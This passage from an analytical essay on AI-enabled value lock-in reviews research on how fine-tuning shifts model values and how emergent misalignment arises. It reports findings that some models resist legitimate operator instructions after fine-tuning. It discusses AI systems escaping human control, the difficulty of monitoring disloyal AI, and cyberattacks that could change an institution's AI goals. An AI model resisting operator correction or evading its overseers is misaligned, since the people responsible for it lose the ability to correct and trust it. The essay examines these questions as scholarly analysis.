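This removes the contradiction. An institution could use resets to keep control, but not to regain it from an AI system that had already taken over, because no one could then reset the system. Someone who is unsure whether people will solve alignment in time can consistently worry about both outcomes.

### Values under further training

When the report appeared in 2022, little direct evidence existed on how stable an AI system's values would be. Researchers have since tested how fine-tuning, or further training on new data, affects the values of language models. These experiments are a limited test of the drift argument, because the models are much less capable than the AGI the report assumes and the training is short. But they show whether learning one thing can change how a model behaves elsewhere.

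*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed at different stages of training. These opinions changed early in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In one Llama model, the expected probability of a neutral stance on a topic shifted by 0.38. Later training on people's preferences between answers changed the models' values very little. Two datasets meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions gave the same base model different values. So developers can give a model values without intending to, and those values may survive some further training.

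Other training can greatly alter a model's values. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and suggests that this may be a structural property of fine-tuning. Harmful data can affect behaviour far beyond the data's subject, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), narrow fine-tuning led to broadly misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. These results support the concern that a model's values are not cleanly separate from what it learns.

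Yet values and abilities are not completely entangled. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to show a malicious character in a narrow area, such as health or car maintenance. The models showed this character in other areas too, but their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. An institution might therefore be able to correct a system's values without making it less useful, but it could not rely on a loss of competence as a sign that the system had drifted.

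There is also some evidence that developers can prevent drift. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, researchers blocked changes to the part of the model's internal activity associated with its persona during fine-tuning. After two passes through the data, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the block. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) took a different approach. Researchers first rewarded a model for beneficial traits and then trained it to give bad health advice. Its scores on broader tests of alignment fell much less than those of a model without the earlier training:

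| Test | Fall without the earlier training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with a written specification of behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The paper describes this evidence as preliminary. The comparison model had not received an equal amount of other reinforcement learning, so the benefit might come from additional training of any kind.

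A model may also retain traces of values it seems to have lost. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a "rehearsal priming effect", in which a model that has lost its safety behaviour relearns it much faster than it first learned it. An institution could use this effect to restore a system's values without discarding everything the system had learned since.

All of these experiments changed the models' weights. An institution could avoid that kind of drift by keeping the weights fixed and restoring the original model when necessary, as the 2022 report proposes. Its systems could then learn only from the information they are given while working, which might be enough for a system judging one case but not for one that has to master a new science. The results so far suggest that drift is a problem for systems that continue to train, and that developers can reduce it, at least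 over short periods and for the changes they know to look for.

Values can also persist when they are unwanted. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky", because models that easily lose their safety behaviour under fine-tuning may still resist legitimate instructions from the operator deploying them. Further fine-tuning did not reliably reduce this resistance, and under some conditions made it worse. An institution with such AI systems could lose some of the values it wanted to keep and still be unable to change others.

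## Whether a dominant institution could be overthrown

Even if an institution's AI systems never drifted, it could still lose power to an enemy or a disaster. The 2022 report's third claim is that an institution that started out strong enough would be very unlikely to lose power this way. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and enable it to defend itself against external threats. They argue that it could then pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

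### The dominance condition

The detailed argument starts from what Finnveden and colleagues call a "dominant institution", which meets three conditions:

- It has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a time.
- It can produce any number of AI agents that stay aligned with it.
- It tries to survive and to keep its coercive power for as long as possible.

The argument doesn't depend on how the institution became dominant. The great powers could have created it by agreement, or it could have conquered the world. The report does not explain how an institution would become dominant, a question that later writers on the concentration of power took up. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still think that no institution will ever be dominant.

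The survival condition also excludes some institutions that nobody could defeat. For example, a caretaker government might have no rivals, but it would still end after a century if its AI systems were designed to dissolve it then.

An institution assumed to be dominant has uncontested power, so it is already safe from its present rivals. The case that it would stay in power still requires showing that no weak group could become dangerous later and that nothing could destroy the institution everywhere at once.

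### Natural disasters

The institution could keep copies of its AI systems, records and equipment all over the Earth, so only a global disaster could prevent it from rebuilding. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance this century of causing extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. If the risk per century stayed the same, a civilisation would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. A 90% chance would require a risk about ten times lower, so the argument works only if a civilisation run by AI would be much hardier than ours.

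There are good reasons to expect that a dominant institution run by AI systems would survive natural disasters. Asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because they can throw up enough dust to block the sun for years, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy during that time. A large enough object could melt the Earth's surface. But the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, did its global damage mainly through the atmosphere, and much larger ones are significantly rarer. Future technology would probably make it possible to detect and deflect them.

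Computer viruses could affect machines, though diseases would not. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could stop people from creating such a virus, and that one would be very unlikely to evolve by itself. Biological viruses evolve because copying errors produce variation, and digital error correction would eliminate almost all such errors. AI systems would still differ a little because of their different experiences. Frequent resets would reduce these differences, and supervisors could look for any fault that seemed to be copying itself.

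These measures protect the institution's machines, but not necessarily its people. Stored energy could keep the AI systems running through several years of darkness, but the human population would starve unless the institution had also stored food. An institution meant to preserve democracy would fail if all the voters died.

### Strikes and revolts

A dominant institution could have AI do all the work it needed, from commanding the army to producing energy, so even a general strike would not endanger it. Finnveden and colleagues also see no fundamental barrier to such an institution administering the whole world, since China already governs close to a fifth of the world's population. If markets proved indispensable, for example because prices convey useful information, the institution could organise its AI systems through markets.

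This part of the argument relies on defining AGI as AI that can do every task. If AI could do only office work, the institution would still depend on the people who mined its metals and repaired its power lines, and those people could bring it down by stopping work.

With full automation, people could harm the institution only by attacking it. In principle, it could prevent this by replacing everyone with loyal AI systems, but Finnveden and colleagues call this "omnicidal" approach wildly excessive. They also consider assigning a loyal AI system to watch each person constantly, which they think is still much more than stability would require.

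The watchers would sometimes make mistakes, but a serious plot would probably take many steps. If the watchers had an independent 50% chance of noticing each step, a plot with ten steps would have about a one in 1,000 chance of staying secret. With thirty steps, the chance would be about one in a billion. Even so, an institution that faced a new ten-step plot every year would probably miss one within about a thousand years. To last a million years, it would have to get better at catching plots, and Finnveden and colleagues expect that it could learn from every mistake it noticed. The calculation holds only if the plotters don't find a blind spot that all the watchers share.

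Disloyal AI systems could be harder to monitor than people, because an overseer much less capable than the system might not understand the purpose or consequences of its actions. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by banning AI better than its own. An institution that stopped its own AI research to avoid drift would therefore have to stop everyone else's too.

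An institution could make revolution impossible without taking away the population's political influence, since it could still let people change the system by voting.

### The cost of watching everyone

Finnveden and colleagues argue that even constant surveillance of every person would be affordable. In 2022, they estimated that renting eight Nvidia A100 AI chips cost about $10 an hour. Together, these chips can perform 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is probably similar to or greater than the computing power of a human brain.

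At $10 an hour, a watcher for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year ($10 × 8,760 hours × 8 billion), or about seven times world output in 2022. But Finnveden and colleagues note that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of about 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years at those rates, the annual cost would be between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion. These totals are calculated from the report's inputs and are not forecasts. They leave out the cost of cameras and networks, and they assume that software exists that can use this hardware as well as a person uses a brain.

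Prices in 2026 are still far too high for this kind of surveillance. In August, Amazon's cloud price list, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, listed eight A100s at $11.80 an hour, paid in advance. One B200, a newer Nvidia chip, has roughly the same computing power as those eight. Amazon charged $12.36 an hour for one, but market prices were lower. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $3.68 for April, and the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports $5.50 to $5.80 for August.

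| Hardware for one watcher | Price per hour | Annual cost for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s, 2022 | $10 | $700 trillion |
| The same computing power ten years later, if the price falls 6-fold | $1.67 | $117 trillion |
| The same computing power ten years later, if the price falls 300-fold | $0.03 | $2.3 trillion |
| Eight A100s from AWS, August 2026 | $11.80 | $830 trillion |
| One B200 from AWS, August 2026 | $12.36 | $870 trillion |
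| One B200 at the market price, April 2026 | $3.68 | $260 trillion |
| One B200 at the market price, August 2026 | $5.50–5.80 | $390–410 trillion |

The 2026 totals are between about two and seven times world output. If prices had followed the historical range since 2022, the original $10 would have fallen to between $1 and $5. The market prices are near the slow end of that range, and the AWS prices have not fallen.

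This comparison is rough because the $10 was probably a discounted rate. Holori's *AWS p4d.24xlarge Price* lists the standard rate for eight A100s as $21.96 in July 2026. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* reports a 33% cut in 2025, so the rate was previously about $33. Rents also depend on demand. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even the A100, now six years old, costs more to rent than it did in January 2026. An institution that owned the world's chip factories would not have to pay these market prices.

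An institution that assigned an AI watcher to every person would still need enough chips and electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and required over 10 gigawatts of power. A watcher with the computing power of eight A100s, another Nvidia chip, would need about two and a half H100s, so all of these chips could run about six million watchers, or one for every 1,300 people. At the same efficiency, a watcher for everyone would require about 13,000 gigawatts, several times what the world's power stations now produce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock of chips tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, there would be enough chips in less than seven years, but the electricity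 supply could hardly grow as fast.

AGI could greatly reduce the resources all of this requires. Finnveden and colleagues expect it to speed up technological progress and make the world far richer, and they expect AI systems to greatly outnumber people by default. If there were a hundred AI systems for every person, assigning one to watch each person would use only 1% of them. The resources required are therefore a more serious obstacle in an institution's early years than later.

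Simpler AI can already do some of this work. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, writes that analysing video with an AI model appears to cost roughly 10 cents an hour. At that price, analysing continuous video of everyone would cost about $7 trillion a year, or 6% of world output. Such a model would miss things a human would notice, but it could refer suspicious scenes to a more capable system. Referring 1% of the video to a system running on a B200 would add about $4 trillion a year at August's market price.

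### Why much less surveillance might be enough

Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely, although they consider this part of their argument more speculative. They think it would mainly have to control access to military power and stop people from escaping its rule. It might also have to limit the spread of some ideas.

Rebels might try to build defences strong enough to hold off the institution. They would need so much equipment that the institution could probably detect them with little or no surveillance. They might instead try to destroy the institution, but it would have copies of everything important around the world, so the destruction would have to be worldwide.

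New technology could make destruction on that scale easier. A weak group with a sufficiently destructive weapon could cause it even if no invention would let the group defeat the institution in a war. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Bostrom for the possibility that preventing anyone from building such a weapon might require extensive surveillance. They add that any civilisation that wanted to avoid imminent destruction would have to deal with these weapons, so the problem is not specific to lock-in. That is true, but it also means that being dominant would not automatically protect an institution from them.

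Censorship matters in human dictatorships because dangerous ideas can spread to the soldiers and officials who keep the ruler in power. It would matter much less if loyal AI systems did those jobs. The institution could then allow free speech and still rule forever, because the population could not threaten it even if everyone hated it.

Escape into space would be a more serious problem. People who settled beyond the institution's reach could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect that the institution might have to prevent unauthorised space travel, at least until it controlled all accessible resources in space. It could avoid the problem by halting technological progress before interstellar travel became possible. If it let progress continue, the danger would be greatest after such travel became possible but before its own settlers had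 claimed everything within reach, because a single launch it failed to stop could then create a lasting rival.

The institution also might not need perfectly loyal AI in every essential role. It could instead supervise some systems, or get an important service from several providers that are unlikely to fail at the same time.

### Cyberattacks

Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity when they consider threats from people and AI systems under the institution's rule, because centralised power might make it easier to cause damage worldwide.

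A cyberattack could get around many defences that would work against other threats. A small group could prepare one without building a visible military force. Storing copies in distant places would not help if they all ran the same vulnerable software and the attackers could reach them. An attack might also change the goals of the institution's own AI systems, and the rest of the argument depends on those systems being loyal.

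The institution could keep some backups offline to restore its systems after an attack. It could also use several different AI designs, so that no single flaw would affect all of them. But it would then have to align each design separately, and their values might differ slightly. Finnveden and colleagues warn that such differences could lead to conflict between parts of an institution. This is one reason they favour a central authority to interpret a complex goal, even though it would be a single point of failure. They suggest reducing that risk by having several interpreters, who would settle disagreements before the rest of the institution acted on an interpretation. Someone who compromised all of the interpreters could still redirect the whole institution.

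### Aliens and the limits on duration

Alien civilisations are the main exception to the claim that a dominant institution could keep its power. Aliens might already be stronger than the institution when it first met them, and it would have had no opportunity to hold them back. The second law of thermodynamics also implies that the institution would eventually run out of usable energy. Some physical event might disrupt the whole universe before then, but Finnveden and colleagues know of none that standard cosmology predicts.

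They are most confident about the shorter span of millions of years on Earth. Unknown physical events are harder to rule out over trillions of years, because the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years.

They think it more likely than not that such a society could last a trillion years, leaving aliens aside, and give at least 20% as a more cautious figure. These estimates don't cover whether anyone will create one. To have a 90% chance of lasting a trillion years, a society with a constant annual risk of collapse would need that risk to be about one in ten trillion, a million times lower than if it only had to last a million years.

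Finnveden and colleagues call their argument about preventing disruption solid. This seems reasonable for strikes and asteroids, but too confident for cyberattacks, given their own doubts. The argument also assumes that the institution's AI systems are loyal, so a real institution's prospects could be no better than its chances of solving alignment and preventing drift.

A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle a few nearby solar systems and stay in contact, with a delay of a few years for each message. It could also spread across many galaxies, but its most distant settlements would then be too far apart to communicate. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in could survive this loss of contact if every expedition had stable values. The expeditions could also carry identical rules for resolving any differences if two settlements met again. Spreading across galaxies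 would protect the civilisation from any local disaster, but if one settlement's values drifted, the others might not find out for millions of years.

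## Whether lock-in would actually happen

Even if nobody could overthrow a dominant institution, people might never create one. Finnveden and colleagues, who argue mainly that lock-in is feasible, accept that perhaps almost nobody would want an ultra-stable institution whose goal they could not later change. They also accept that most people might reach fairly similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough, which would make it much less important who founded the institution.

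Finnveden and colleagues estimate that a trillion-year society is probably possible, but this only sets an upper limit on the chance that one will exist. A forecast would also need the probability that some group gains enough power, or enough agreement from others, and the probability that this group then chooses lock-in. They estimate neither probability.

### The ratchet

Karnofsky argues that the chance that lock-in will have happened grows over time. A society that opposes lock-in can still change its mind later, whereas a few years under a government that wants it could settle things indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues make the same argument in terms of probability. If society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it should eventually end up in one.

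If the chance of lock-in is 0.1% a year, the probability that a society stays open for 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the probability of lock-in within that time is about 63%. Over 10,000 years, the probability of staying open falls to about 1 in 22,000.

If the yearly chance of lock-in instead starts at 0.1% and declines smoothly, halving every century, the yearly chances add up to only about 0.144 over all of time (0.001 × 100 / ln 2). The probability of ever reaching lock-in is then 1 − e^(−0.144), or about 13%. Nearly all of that risk comes in the first few centuries, so a society that got through them would probably stay open forever.

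If the yearly chance of lock-in declines more slowly, lock-in is still certain eventually but may take an extremely long time. One example is a chance that falls to half its original value after one century, a third after two and a quarter after three.

| Yearly chance, starting at 0.1% | Lock-in within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Within a million years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
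| Stays constant | 10% | 63% | Over 99.99% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on | 7% | 21% | 37% | 60% | 100% |
| Halves every century | 7% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

So a long future makes lock-in likely only if the yearly chance of it doesn't fall too quickly. Finnveden and colleagues reply that many stable states don't seem too unlikely at present, so if all of them ever became permanently very unlikely, at least some minimal stabilisation must already have happened. For example, a world constitution that permanently prevented anyone from becoming dictator would reduce the chance of a lasting dictatorship to almost nothing, but the constitution would itself be a permanent feature of the world.

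This reply is hard to refute, mainly because it counts so many outcomes as lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues include both extinction and scattering across space until no one could control everyone, either of which would end the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Even a permanent loss of interest in controlling the future would be a stable feature of people's values. The ratchet therefore gives good reason to expect that something important will eventually be settled, but much less reason to expect a permanent ruler or a detailed set of permanent values, since the constitution might prevent dictatorship and leave everything else open.

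The argument also assumes that locked-in societies never reopen. If they sometimes did, the share of time the world spent locked in would depend on the rates of both entering and leaving lock-in. With a 0.1% yearly chance of entering and a one in ten million yearly chance of leaving, the world would be locked in about 99.99% of the time. If both chances were 0.1%, it would be locked in only half of the time, in periods that lasted 1,000 years on average. The ratchet argument therefore depends on the arguments about drift and rebellion to show that leaving is rare.

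In his 2020 essay *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik asked whether those who control a civilisation will eventually keep their goals from changing. The ratchet mainly supports the view that lock-in will happen eventually. It offers little support for Karnofsky's focus on this century, since a constant chance of 0.1% a year gives only about a 7% probability of lock-in by 2100.

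Karnofsky notes, however, that digital people could run much faster than humans, so a lot of "time" could pass before the century ends. If their politics moved a hundred times as fast as ours, ten calendar years would contain 1,000 years' worth of political change, enough for the total risk to reach the 63% in the table. But any decline in the risk might speed up too. A risk that would have halved every century would then halve every year, and the total would still be 13%.

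### Who would want stability

Groups other than authoritarian rulers might also want a permanent order. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a libertarian group might want very long-lasting constraints against interfering with people's freedom. Even groups so unsure about the future that they would rather leave it to later generations might want to guarantee good conditions for those generations' deliberation. That guarantee would have to withstand everything except the conclusions people eventually reached.

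Fear of catastrophe could unite groups that agree on little else. If a weapon could destroy civilisation, people would want to prevent its use forever, not just for 1,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues apply the same reasoning to lock-in. People who fear that someone will impose bad, inflexible values might want to rule that out permanently. But anyone powerful enough to prevent every such attempt might also be able to impose such values themselves.

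These motives make it likely that somebody will want some kind of permanence. They don't show that any one kind will win, because a libertarian group and a dictator would each try to prevent what the other wanted.

If AGI sped up wars and shifts of power, as Finnveden and colleagues expect, even human leaders who don't care about the distant future might need a much more stable society just to live out their natural lives. If history ran a hundred times faster, a leader with 40 years left would have to survive as much upheaval as now occurs in 4,000 years.

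For a 90% chance of keeping power for those 40 years, the leader would need a yearly risk of about 0.26%. A 90% chance of lasting a million years would require a risk 25,000 times lower, so a selfish leader would have no direct reason to reduce the risk nearly that far. But Finnveden and colleagues think that the leader's early efforts might include much of the one-time work that stability requires, such as setting up central enforcement of international agreements and new forms of government that make it easy to keep checking essential AI systems. Reducing the risk by another few orders of magnitude might then take little extra effort, although they acknowledge that each further reduction could instead be harder than the last. Longer lives would also narrow the gap, since a leader who expected to live for 10,000 years would need a yearly risk only a hundred times higher than the one required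 for a million years.

An institution could become stable gradually, so it would not have to pay for all of this at once or start with all the necessary technology. This makes lock-in more likely, since a group could start the process without having decided to make anything permanent. Gradual lock-in might also be harder to oppose, because no single step would look decisive.

A much richer society could also afford more stability. If stability took 10% of output, a world a hundred times richer than today's could pay for it and still have ninety times today's income. Finnveden and colleagues mention Leopold Aschenbrenner's related argument that greater wealth gives people more reason to invest in reducing existential risk.

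### Agreements that nobody could break

Finnveden and colleagues think disagreement between powerful actors is a significantly larger obstacle than cost. Part of the difficulty is a commitment problem. Two states might both prefer sharing power to fighting a war. But if one expects to be far stronger in twenty years, it can't credibly promise to keep the agreement then, and the other might fight while it still can.

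AI might solve this problem. The two states could jointly design AI systems to uphold their compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Neither state would then need to trust the other's future leaders. Finnveden and colleagues call the idea speculative. If it worked, the states might lock in their compromise even though they only wanted to avoid a war, because the AI systems would keep enforcing it after circumstances had changed.

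Building such an enforcer would require another kind of trust. Leong (2024) shared a paper by Leonard Dung in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, and commenters discussed whether humans and AI systems could bargain instead of fighting. Wei Dai asked how humans would know that a mechanism proposed by the AI side wasn't a trick. Two states might face a milder version of this problem, because the state that knew less about AI could not easily check whether the enforcer was secretly loyal to the other.

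Wei Dai also pointed out that the two sides might disagree about who would win a war. If one side thinks it has a 99% chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 50% chance, each may refuse any settlement worth less than it expects to gain by fighting. Together they could demand 149% of what there is to divide. A perfectly reliable enforcer would not help, because they would have no agreement for it to enforce.

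Matthew Barnett, who argued the other side in the same discussion, replied that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade, even between parties with no aims in common. He thought war between humans and AI was plausible but not the default. If he is right, powerful actors will usually reach some agreement, but they might prefer an agreement they could renegotiate every few decades, and that would not produce lock-in.

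### Hanson's case for continued change

Robin Hanson has repeatedly disputed the idea that values will soon stop changing. In his 2018 post *On value drift*, he wrote that past changes in values looked like a random walk, with no obvious limit to how far they could go. He thought most human value drift came from new humans, and did not see why new humans with new values were less of a problem than new AI systems with new values.

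A society whose values drifted at random might eventually come to favour lock-in, which would support the ratchet, but it might also drift away from lock-in and never return. A random walk along a line is certain to return to its starting point eventually, whereas one on a three-dimensional grid has only about a 34% chance of doing so. Values can vary in far more than three ways, which would make a return even less likely. However, people with very different values could all want to make their own values permanent, so a drifting society would have many opportunities to reach lock-in.

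Hanson's 2021 critique of Karnofsky emphasised competition between societies. A government with complete control over its own people could still come under attack from outside, so it would have to keep adapting. Karnofsky accepted that technology might not remove this source of change.

The following year, Hanson raised further objections in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argued that immortality does not lead to a takeover. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete. He also argued that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but in Hanson's words, it "consistently rots".

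These examples are a good objection to arguments that rely on immortality alone, but less so to the report by Finnveden and colleagues, which also relies on error correction, resets and supervision. Firms and nations have had to recruit new people, and software usually stops working well because its environment changes. An institution that controlled its own recruits and much of its environment could prevent some of this change, though perhaps only by giving up progress.

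Hanson's doubts about how anyone would gain control of the world are more damaging. He thought the only scenario MacAskill offered that seemed even remotely likely to produce a permanent takeover was "foom", in which one AI system improves so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind, and he was sceptical of such scenarios. Finnveden and colleagues don't need foom, because the great powers could create a dominant institution by agreement. But anyone who rejects foom and still expects lock-in has to believe either that rivals will make such an agreement or that one of them will win more slowly.

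He also objected that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its values would not last forever. The objection limits how long lock-in could last but hardly affects whether it happens, because a billion years is a thousand times the million-year standard. Finnveden and colleagues also cite models suggesting that the first sight of another civilisation is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to aliens.

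Hanson accepted that competition might eventually make values converge, and guessed that they would converge much faster if people gave central organisations the power to regulate competition. He had in mind MacAskill's proposals, such as international limits on a country's population and a long period of reflection before any irreversible choice. He thought that a power able to enforce these could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill feared.

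### Karnofsky's three futures

Karnofsky responded to the 2021 critique in two ways. He first gave reasons why military competition might end. Whoever first developed AI that could automate science might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead within months, and then take control. Fearing this, the major powers might divide up the galaxy beforehand and promise never to enter one another's territory. Or space settlements might be so much easier to defend than to attack that nobody would attack them.

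None of these is certain. The first requires very rapid progress, which Hanson doubts, and the second faces the commitment problem. The third depends on facts about weapons and distances that nobody yet knows. But the three are fairly different, so an argument against one doesn't rule out the others. They could also work together, for instance if attacks remained possible but attackers would lose so much that no power wanted to start a war.

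Karnofsky's second response was that continued competition would not necessarily make the future unpredictable. He distinguished three possible long-run futures:

- "Full discretionary lock-in", in which governments fix whatever they choose, requires nearly every source of change to disappear and governments to want lock-in.
- Under "predictable competitive dynamics", the most productive and aggressive digital beings fill most of the galaxy, and they may do little except compete for resources.
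- In "true dynamism", important events remain unpredictable, perhaps because people prevent the other two futures by enforcing some diversity.

Karnofsky thought Hanson's vision was close to the second future. He read the 2021 critique as implying that population would grow until almost everyone had to work constantly to survive. If he was right, he and Hanson disagreed more about whether anyone would get to choose the long-run future than about whether it could be predictable.

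Karnofsky then supposed that the three futures were equally likely, which would make the chance of a largely predictable outcome two in three. He argued that even if true dynamism came about, establishing it could still be the most important development of all time, because one of the other two futures could have shaped the galaxy instead.

This defends his claim about the century's importance better than it shows that lock-in is likely. The equal probabilities are only an illustration, and he assumes that this century would decide between the three. If competition continued for another 10,000 years before one side won, the decisive period would come much later. His account of true dynamism also raises Hanson's worry about regulation, since whoever enforced diversity across the galaxy would need enough power to end it.

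### Lock-in with several powers

In the forum discussion of the 2022 report, Finnveden agreed that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice, but he saw a "non-trivial probability" that a dominant institution would exist. He described two ways a world of several powers could become stable. All the relevant actors might agree to set up one or more lasting compromise institutions. Or each might stabilise itself separately, and their interactions might become very predictable, for example because defence was much easier than attack.

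These possibilities closely resemble Karnofsky's negotiated division of the galaxy and his easily defended settlements. Finnveden acknowledged that he believed they might happen largely because they sounded plausible and he had not heard great arguments for being confident in any particular alternative. Those reasons justify taking lock-in seriously, but they don't justify calling it likely.

The ratchet might also work on each power separately. If a hundred independent powers each had a 0.1% chance of locking themselves in every year, the first would do so after about ten years on average. If locked-in societies adapted more slowly than open ones, the open ones might conquer or outgrow them, and the world as a whole could stay open. But if defence was easy, the locked-in societies would survive and slowly become more numerous.

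Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, described how long-lasting influence might arise without a takeover or any agreement. He observed that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had a small, or at least unpredictable, effect on today's world. He thought there was a good chance that AI would change this, so that who owned what shortly after human-level AI arrived could matter for a very long time. He presented this as a prediction, without judging whether it would be good.

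People have always passed wealth on to heirs who might want something different, but AI systems could share their owner's values and give the same values to the systems they build. Suppose a group that wants to build temples owns 10% of the world's machines. If those machines build more machines with the same goal, and everyone's holdings grow at the same rate, the group will still control 10% of the world's resources a thousand years later, without anyone having conquered anyone else.

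This example depends on equal growth. If the temple-builders' wealth grew by 2% a year and everyone else's by 3%, their share would fall from 10% to less than 0.001% in a thousand years. With the rates reversed, it would rise to more than 99.9%. A small but lasting difference in saving or productivity would overturn almost any initial distribution. The world would then move towards Karnofsky's second future, in which the values that helped their holders grow fastest would prevail. Christiano's prediction is most convincing if owners can give their AI systems any values they like without making them less productive, and if most owners are about equally willing to save.

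### Whether delaying AI would change the odds

In April 2024, in the discussion under Leong's post, Barnett separated the question of whether lock-in is likely from the question of whether anything people do now would change its probability. He had argued that civilisation has never had much central control over its cultural values, and that cultural and evolutionary forces could push those values far from today's even if people aligned AI. Ryan Greenblatt replied that groups in power could now become immortal and that digital minds would be possible, and referred Barnett to *AGI and Lock-in*.

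Barnett doubted that any group would keep about the same power forever without changing, dying or rotting, but he accepted that AGI could make some forms of value lock-in more likely. He gave what he called a "quick and loose" answer to whether lock-in would probably occur at some point, especially soon after human labour became more or less obsolete. He thought some forms were likely, and a strong form was plausible but unlikely.

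His second question was whether lock-in would become more likely if people spent another century on technical alignment research before going ahead with AI. He suspected that it would, but only slightly. An increase makes sense, because an institution can't rely on AI to preserve its values unless it knows how to align AI with them. The size of the increase is much harder to judge. If AI systems would themselves solve alignment soon after AGI arrived, an extra century of human research would make little difference. If the first powerful systems would otherwise escape human control, the research could greatly affect whose values became locked in, but perhaps only slightly affect whether any did, since misaligned systems might preserve their own goals just as firmly.

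## Risk, opportunity or both

Most early authors thought lock-in could turn out very badly or quite well, depending on what became permanent and who chose it, but they wrote more about the bad cases. Karnofsky called lock-in a "scary possibility by default", but could imagine good kinds, such as permanent protection for human rights. He also saw an opportunity to prevent lock-in, and argued that this chance might be enough to make ours the most important century.

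He was much less sure what anyone should do about it. In an essay summarised by Future Matters, he listed several issues that transformative AI would raise, including policies and norms that might persist. He was inclined to put misaligned AI and imbalances of power first, because he was very uncertain whether work on the other issues would do good or harm.

Finnveden and colleagues give three reasons for their interest in lock-in. Stable institutions could be an existential risk if they enforced badly chosen and inflexible values. Humane values and institutions such as liberal democracy might need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. And if people can make almost any values last, they can greatly influence the distant future and should think carefully about how to do it well. But their 2022 report has only a few short paragraphs on whether it would be good to build very stable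 institutions. They suggest that people might want to enshrine some basic human rights, and that some stability might be necessary to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values.

Finnveden was more direct when he spoke for himself, telling Future Matters that it would be a "huge tragedy" if someone imposed an arbitrary set of values on the world forever, without much thought or with input from only a few people. He hoped for futures in which everyone had a say, argued vigorously about values and tried seriously to compromise. But he thought some stability could be very good, for instance if it made extinction unlikely or made it hard for a small group to seize power.

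### What We Owe the Future

MacAskill's book is the longest popular treatment of value lock-in. While writing it, he wanted to refer to Riedel's unfinished notes, and his wish to see them completed led to the 2022 report.

His main historical case is the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China. One was Confucianism, whose founder believed that self-improvement led to spiritual transformation, as the video channel A Happier World explains in a film inspired by the book. The Mohists taught that people should care equally about everyone, and the Legalists wanted a strong state with harsh laws. The state of Qin adopted Legalism, conquered its rivals in 221 BC and suppressed other schools, but its dynasty fell after 15 years. The Han dynasty later made Confucianism the official philosophy, and it remained dominant for most of the next two thousand years.

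MacAskill sees a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" in cases like this. The Qin rulers failed to fix China's values and the Han succeeded, at least by historical standards, but neither result is evidence about which philosophy was right. The case shows that values can become entrenched, but it doesn't show that this can be permanent. Two thousand years is only 0.2% of a million years, and Confucianism lost its official position in the early twentieth century, after foreign powers had repeatedly defeated China.

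The abolition of slavery is MacAskill's key example of moral progress. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser, 2023) notes that he gives much of the credit to Quaker campaigners inspired by Benjamin Lay. If a few campaigners mattered that much, abolition was not inevitable, and a lock-in before their campaign could have preserved slavery.

MacAskill applies the same reasoning to the present. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won World War II, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He concluded that we are probably very far from the moral truth and should not lock in today's Western values.

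MacAskill thinks AGI raises the stakes because it could speed up technological progress and its software could outlast any machine that runs it. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes him on three ways people might use AGI to extend their values into the future. They could build AI agents with goals close to their own, write a detailed description of the future they want into an AGI's goals, or upload themselves. He also suggests that companies or international organisations might use AGI to become more powerful than any private body since the East India Company, which ruled large parts of India.

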